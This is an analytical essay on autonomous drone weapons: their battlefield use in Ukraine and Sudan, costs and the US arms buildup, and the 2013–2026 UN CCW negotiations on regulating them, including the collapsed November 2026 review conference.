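If the investigators are right, a person chose the petrol station and the drone selected an object within it, not the three people it killed. That would make the drone an autonomous weapon with very little scope to choose its target.

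Later reports often fail to distinguish guidance from target selection. On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. She adds that some Russian designs can find and attack targets without an operator, but she does not say that the drones over Kyiv did so. Autonomous guidance was already in use in the 1980s, when American Tomahawk cruise missiles navigated by matching camera images to stored pictures, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*.

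Two accounts published on 21 November 2026 seem to disagree about how far autonomous weapons have spread. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark says, "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians and proliferating to bad actors." In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the Associated Press reports that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in select instances but have not been widely rolled out.

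Both can be true, since Tegmark does not say how often it happens. Much of the remaining difference comes from definitions. If a "slaughterbot" must choose its own target, his claim about civilians rests mainly on three deaths in Zaporizhzhia. If the word also covers terminal guidance, there are probably many more cases, but in those a person chose the target. His claim about bad actors holds if he means Russia, but no public evidence shows a terrorist group or militia using weapons that choose their own targets.

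### Cheap mass production

The signatories were right that small armed drones would be cheap and that countries would make them in huge numbers. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small piloted attack drones in 2025, up from more than 1.5 million in 2024, and a simple one costs around $500.

Price alone is misleading because many drones miss. Watling and Reynolds found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. Bondar estimated in 2025 that software that takes over the final approach can raise the success rate to 70 to 80 percent. The table below uses the midpoint of each range, with round prices and assumed hit rates for the shell and the missile.

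| Weapon | Price | Share that hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted drone | $500 | 30% | about $1,700 |
| The same drone with a $400 guidance computer | $900 | 75% | $1,200 |
| Unguided 155 mm artillery shell | $3,000 | 5% | $60,000 |
| Javelin anti-tank missile | $200,000 | 90% | about $222,000 |

A drone carries a small charge, so a tank may survive several hits. But even ten hits by piloted drones would cost about $17,000, less than a tenth of the price of one Javelin. Nearly all of this saving comes from the drone. The computer saves another $500 per hit if it works as well as Bondar estimated, but it saves nothing if the hit rate rises only to 50 percent.

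Autonomy is also cheap. The minicomputers found in Zaporizhzhia are civilian products that cost several hundred dollars. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but resellers do. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) observes that Russia developed its autonomous drone while struggling in the wider AI race. The same computer can steer towards a target that a pilot has marked or look for one itself. An army with terminal guidance therefore already has most of the hardware for an autonomous weapon, though it may lack reliable enough software.

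### Spread to armed groups and weaker states

Armed drones have spread much as the signatories feared. In Sudan, both the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have used them in the war they have fought since April 2023. In May 2025 drones struck the airport, fuel depots and power supply of Port Sudan, the army's wartime capital, far from the front. The army blamed the Rapid Support Forces. Amnesty International identified Chinese guided bombs that drones had dropped in Sudan, and concluded that the United Arab Emirates had almost certainly supplied them. The Emirates denies arming the Rapid Support Forces. The army has flown Iranian and Turkish drones.

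In Sudan, a paramilitary force can now attack a city hundreds of kilometres away without jets or pilots to fly them. States appear to have supplied its more capable drones, which fits the 2015 forecast that weapons would reach armed groups after armies had them. But nobody has shown that drones in Sudan choose their own targets. They are remotely piloted or pre-programmed, so they fall outside the signatories' definition of autonomous weapons, but they have still been deadly to civilians.

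Ukraine is weaker than Russia and has far fewer soldiers, but it has gained from drones. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line that machines increasingly hold. The signatories wrote mostly about what warlords and dictators would do with cheap weapons, and much less about how those weapons might help a country under invasion.

### The arms race

Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 that the Pentagon would create an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the American military's scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters. Under a memo of 30 November, the command is to begin operating on 1 October 2027, with the task of "winning the cost exchange" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress still has to authorise the command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate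 existing powers if Congress does not act.

The Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for its drone initiative in fiscal 2027, and Hegseth wants roughly $50 billion more as a one-time investment in autonomous and robotic systems. He expects "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year", rising to millions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*.

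"Autonomous" describes this spending only loosely. The request includes $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems and $14.4 billion to defend against them, but only $4.5 billion, about 8 percent of the total, for "collaborative autonomy". Some of the other money may pay for weapons that select targets, but the published categories do not show how much. An earlier American programme, Replicator, was meant to deliver thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds by then.

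Other powers are moving the same way. Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military in 2024, and Russia did the same in 2025. China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and submarines at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons technology expert at the University of Notre Dame, describes Russia and Ukraine as racing towards fully autonomous drones. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), she worries that the drones' advantages in battle will push aside human judgement about civilians.

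The forecast of a race has therefore held up well. However, Russia and Ukraine had a more immediate reason to race than the one in the 2015 letter, because each side's jamming made the other's piloted drones less useful. Their race also does not show that one was "virtually inevitable", since nobody knows what the armies would have built without the war.

### Speed and scale

There is no well-documented case of a large autonomous swarm attacking people. The six drones at Zaporizhzhia flew as a group but sent no radio signals, so they were probably following separate instructions rather than coordinating. The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units had used swarm software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times by September 2025, usually with only three drones. The drones coordinated the timing of the attack among themselves, but a person authorised the strike.

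The war in Ukraine has partly confirmed Stuart Russell's argument that a shortage of pilots limits the size of an attack. When Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia and struck several air bases at once on 1 June 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation had used 117 drones and as many operators. Yet Russia launched about 800 drones in one night that September without 800 pilots, because most flew to coordinates entered beforehand. Mass attacks on buildings and power stations therefore do not require autonomous weapons. Autonomy would let an attacker also strike moving targets, including people, on that scale without a pilot for each drone.

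No one has documented a "flash war" of the kind Paul Scharre warned about, although software has made fighting faster. Miron describes networks, Ukraine's Delta and Russia's Svod, that place a drone's sighting on a live map and alert the nearest artillery unit, so that an army can find and strike a target within minutes. That still leaves time for a person to intervene, if they have the information and the inclination.

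### Whether this is a revolution

Historians usually require more than a new weapon before they call a change in warfare a revolution. Andrew Krepinevich, an American defence analyst, argued in *Cavalry to Computer* (1994) that a military revolution requires new technology, military systems that use it, new ways of fighting and new kinds of organisation. Together these must change the character of war and make armies much more effective, often by a factor of ten or more.

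Krepinevich counted ten revolutions since the fourteenth century, including Napoleon's mass armies and the railway, rifle and telegraph. Several of the ten depended on gunpowder, such as siege artillery, warships with cannon and infantry with muskets. By his count, autonomous weapons could be the eleventh at the earliest. In 2001, MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray counted five. Nuclear weapons were the last of these, and gunpowder was not listed separately. The number three comes from picking two famous examples, so it is more useful to ask whether autonomous weapons belong on such a list at all.

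Early sceptics doubted that even drones had revolutionized warfare. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara and four co-authors studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. They found that drones were vulnerable to air defences and jamming, and had neither given attackers a lasting advantage nor made weak armies equal to strong ones. Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in *Back in the Trenches* (2023) that tank losses in Ukraine resembled those of the world wars, and that offensives there succeeded or failed largely according to how well the defenders had prepared.

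Those arguments look dated in one respect, because both works came before armies used small drones by the million, and Calcara and his colleagues mostly studied larger aircraft that armies owned in small numbers. If drones really carry out 95 percent of strikes, they have replaced artillery as the main weapon on the front. Separate drone forces also meet Krepinevich's requirement for new organisations. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, 2026) describes the new American command as part of a shift away from costly conventional weapons. Syzov cites an analysis by the Institute for the Study of War that Ukraine was starting to regain more ground than it lost for the first time since 2023. He reports that experts partly credit drones such as the AI-enabled Hornet, which hit Russian forces on their way to the front.

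Sceptics still have good arguments. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a Ukrainian drone unit, wrote in War on the Rocks in 2025 that most of his team's successful strikes hit targets that other weapons had already damaged or could have dealt with more cheaply. Syzov also notes that neither side had made major gains in the preceding months. Miron thinks the networks that connect drones, maps and artillery matter more than AI inside any single drone.

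A weapon can change warfare without giving the side that adopts it first a lasting advantage. Hegseth named the project to set up the new command after Agincourt, where English longbowmen beat a larger French army in 1415, but Vincent notes that France went on to win the Hundred Years' War. The longbow is part of the first revolution on Krepinevich's list, and French artillery, which helped drive the English out, is part of the second.

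The case that cheap drones have revolutionized warfare is therefore strong, though not settled, and the case that autonomous weapons have done so is much weaker. If every weapon that selects its own targets had vanished from Ukraine in 2026, the front would have looked almost the same, but without piloted drones both armies would have had to fight quite differently. Terminal guidance lies in between, because it makes piloted drones more effective while people still choose the target.

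Autonomy could still have a large effect of its own if it let a few technicians send thousands of drones against moving targets under heavy jamming. McAuliffe considers it plausible that a battlefield will have hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones within the next few years.

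## The UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

The CCW, whose members the founders addressed in 2017, has five protocols. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. To make a new protocol, the parties must agree by consensus, first on a mandate to negotiate and then on a text, so any one of the 128 can block it at either stage. Each state then decides whether to join, so a state can allow a protocol to be adopted without joining it.

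The main precedent for banning a weapon early is the protocol on blinding lasers. In October 1995, before armies used them widely, the parties outlawed laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the protocol, according to a report on the 2026 talks by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

Armies gave up little when the CCW banned blinding lasers in 1995, because they kept their lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs and had plenty of other ways to stop a soldier. Autonomy, by contrast, could be useful in almost any drone, vehicle or ship. The CCW's parties tightened the rules on mines in 1996 and adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003, but they have not banned or restricted any other weapon in the 30 years since the laser ban.

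### From informal meetings to a draft text

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* dates the process from 2013, when the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. They held more such meetings until 2016, when they set up the expert group. It first met in November 2017, after a meeting planned for August was cancelled.

By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles. Among other things, they affirm that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for using them, and that states should consider the risk of terrorists acquiring them, a concern the open letters also raise. The principles are not binding, and none identifies a weapon that armies must not build.

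Even modest agreements were hard to reach. One session ran until 3am and produced very little, according to *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that supports a treaty. The group blamed Russia and the United States for objecting to references to human control as a critical issue. In 2021 the experts could not agree on a report, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*. That December the parties told them to "elaborate, by consensus" possible measures, as quoted in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022).

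In November 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a binding protocol or a voluntary declaration, so states that wanted either one could accept the wording. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024, called it "a carefully crafted formula" in Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

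In den Bosch worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he kept revising as states commented on it. The group met formally for 30 days over three years. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later 76 states supported negotiating, 70 of them CCW parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Those 70 were a majority of the parties, but decisions require consensus.

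### The definition of September 2026

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable" of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

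The group left out weapons for which the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the timing, 日本時事新聞 reports. That appears to exclude terminal guidance, because the pilot has already marked the target. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia is a harder case, because its operator apparently chose only the petrol station, which may not be specific enough to count as a target.

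In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, considers the definition a mixed success. An earlier draft had referred to "functionally integrated" components, which he takes to mean that a device was part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. His example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the weapon under the old wording, but it might be under the new wording because the two operate together. In den Bosch told the group that the new phrase meant the same thing and avoided terms that delegations might understand differently, but Sari doubts this.

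The problem is worse for networks. For example, three drones might watch a road while a computer in a bunker compares their pictures and the nearest of five launchers fires. The machines involved may differ from one attack to the next, so nobody can list the parts of the weapon in advance. The word "capable" widens the definition further, since a sensor might count merely because it could contribute to such an attack. States might then have to put that sensor through the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. Sari does not think a wide definition is necessarily a flaw. It would prevent an army from avoiding the rules by putting the camera, the software and the explosive in separate machines.

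The group also agreed that armies should keep these weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the time and area of an operation, and be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible. It agreed that armies should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too much. In den Bosch called all this "a monumental result" when he presented it to a preparatory meeting, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

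Austria's delegate told the same meeting that the outcome was well below his country's expectations. He said a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and important paragraphs had been removed. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the two countries had removed provisions on ethics and oversight. The Post cited three people familiar with the talks and documents it had reviewed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote that the final text also left out a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour cannot be predicted, although the ban had wide support. In its view, the group had only confirmed general principles of existing law.

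### What the Red Cross and the states want

The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they may operate. The first prohibition follows from the law of armed conflict, because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit cannot judge whether an attack will spare civilians. The second rests more on dignity. When a machine kills someone because sensor readings match a description, nobody has considered the victim as a person, and this objection applies even if the machine makes no mistakes.

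During the November conference, the ICRC urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). More than 100 states had been pushing for new law, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Austria argues that without a protocol, each country will interpret the existing law in its own way, which could undermine that law.

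Russia told the preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law already covers weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form the control takes. The United States said in a working paper of 4 November that it prefers a voluntary document, which states can revise as technology changes and apply without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

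Israel also resisted a timetable for binding rules. Britain welcomed the September report but did not back a statement by 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, calling for a strict mandate to negotiate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

Russia and the United States are partly right about existing law. It already prohibits an army from releasing a weapon in a crowded city if the weapon cannot tell fighters from civilians. But the law does not specify how predictable a weapon has to be, or how long and over how large an area it may search for targets, so a commander can let it search for ten minutes or ten days and claim to have complied either way. Responsibility is also hard to establish afterwards. War crimes usually require some form of intent, so if software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, prosecutors may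 find nobody who meant to kill civilians.

A protocol could at least set limits on time, area and targets. States have made a general rule more specific in this way before. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers, although the law already forbade weapons that cause needless suffering. The American argument for flexibility has some merit, since a protocol written around the cameras and chips of 2026 could become outdated. But a government can drop a voluntary commitment as easily as it can revise one. Google, for example, dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

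The Red Cross and the campaigners argue mainly from law, accountability and dignity, whereas the signatories of the two open letters argued mainly from arms races and the spread of cheap weapons. The measures in the September report mostly concern how armies use the weapons, and an army could follow them and still buy a million autonomous drones. To address the signatories' fears, a treaty would also have to limit production and sales. The humanitarian case does not depend on autonomous weapons being a revolution in warfare, because if it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, it is wrong even if only a few such machines exist.

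### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW parties hold a review conference every five years. A dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the opening day of the conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The day before, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) had reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his accounts of the conference come from one side. Reaching Critical Will, also an advocacy group, had accused Russia of similar obstruction at earlier CCW meetings. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure at the 2026 conference.

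Governments also disagreed about the timetable. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chairing the responsible committee, proposed two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States proposed five years of work on a voluntary document.

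| Plan | Intended result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria and six others | binding protocol | draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | binding protocol | draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | voluntary document | first version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | instrument of undecided legal status | report in 2028 | 10 a year |

By the middle of the week, campaigners at Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed Schialer's plan, and gives the most detailed account of how it then failed.

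By Thursday evening the plan's main provisions were in square brackets, meaning that states had not agreed on them. On Friday afternoon delegates were considering a "framework protocol", although hardly anyone knew what that was. Overnight the treaty's supporters made one concession after another. They accepted, in place of the protocol, an instrument that would have both binding and non-binding provisions and be presumed to be a protocol, and then they gave up the presumption. Under the draft at about 2am on Saturday, the group would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and its chief delegate reportedly insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The Guardian reported that the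 talks collapsed just before 5am.

The final document does not name the states that objected. But Løvold's account fits The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), which reported on Friday that Russia and others were stalling while negotiators considered a non-binding deal.

The change of verb matters less than it seems, because diplomats also use "elaborate" for drawing up treaties. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on Russia's own initiative, set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which states adopted in 2024. But that mandate required a convention, while the text adopted in November 2026 calls only for an "instrument" and leaves its legal status open.

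According to 日本時事新聞, the final document tasks the expert group with drawing up, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should put it into practice. The group will also consider whether the law needs developing. It will meet on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027, and for ten days in 2028. In 2028 it will report to the CCW parties and recommend whether they should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. The 20 meeting days over two years are fewer than the one-year plan would have provided.

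Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively. ABC News also quotes Stop Killer Robots, which lamented a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, who said the decision puts the issue off for two more years. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

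Nakamitsu has a point about the drafting, because the experts must now write the instrument itself, whereas the 2023 mandate only let them put together elements of one. The conference also endorsed their September elements. But the campaigners are right that states have not even committed to aiming for binding rules. The group must also adopt its 2028 report by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a protocol. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had hoped for a binding agreement by the end of 2026, when he leaves office.

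### Routes outside the CCW

Løvold concluded that states serious about regulating these weapons would have to do so elsewhere. One possibility is the General Assembly, which can decide by majority. On 29 October 2026, 163 states in its disarmament committee backed a resolution calling on the CCW parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China. The resolution is not binding, so supporting it commits a government to much less than joining a treaty would.

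The Assembly can also adopt a treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote within a week.

Governments can also negotiate outside the UN, as they did over landmines. The CCW parties had only restricted anti-personnel mines in 1996, so Canada invited the countries that wanted a full ban to negotiate one separately. They finished in 1997, and more than 160 states eventually joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The treaty still helped make the mines disreputable, and the United States largely stopped using them. But Russia has laid them across Ukraine, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

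Russia says moving the talks on autonomous weapons out of the CCW would be counterproductive, but its advice is easy to discount because it has done so much to stall them there. In 2024, Japan made a better argument for staying when it told the UN that effective rules need the participation of the countries with the most advanced technology. A strict treaty without Russia, China and North Korea would restrict Japan but not these neighbours.

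Wide membership achieves little, though, if the rules are weak. Every major army could support a voluntary text that restates existing law while changing almost nothing it does. The CCW also does not guarantee that a strong protocol would have wide membership, since a state that does not block a protocol can still refuse to join it.

A strict treaty among willing states would probably be worth having for the Red Cross's purposes, even without the great powers. It would settle what the law requires of its members and put some pressure on other states. It would do much less about the arms race and mass production that worried the signatories of the open letters, because the countries best able to build autonomous weapons in large numbers would probably not join. Members could refuse to sell components to those countries, but resellers could still supply them, as they already supply Russia with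 minicomputers.
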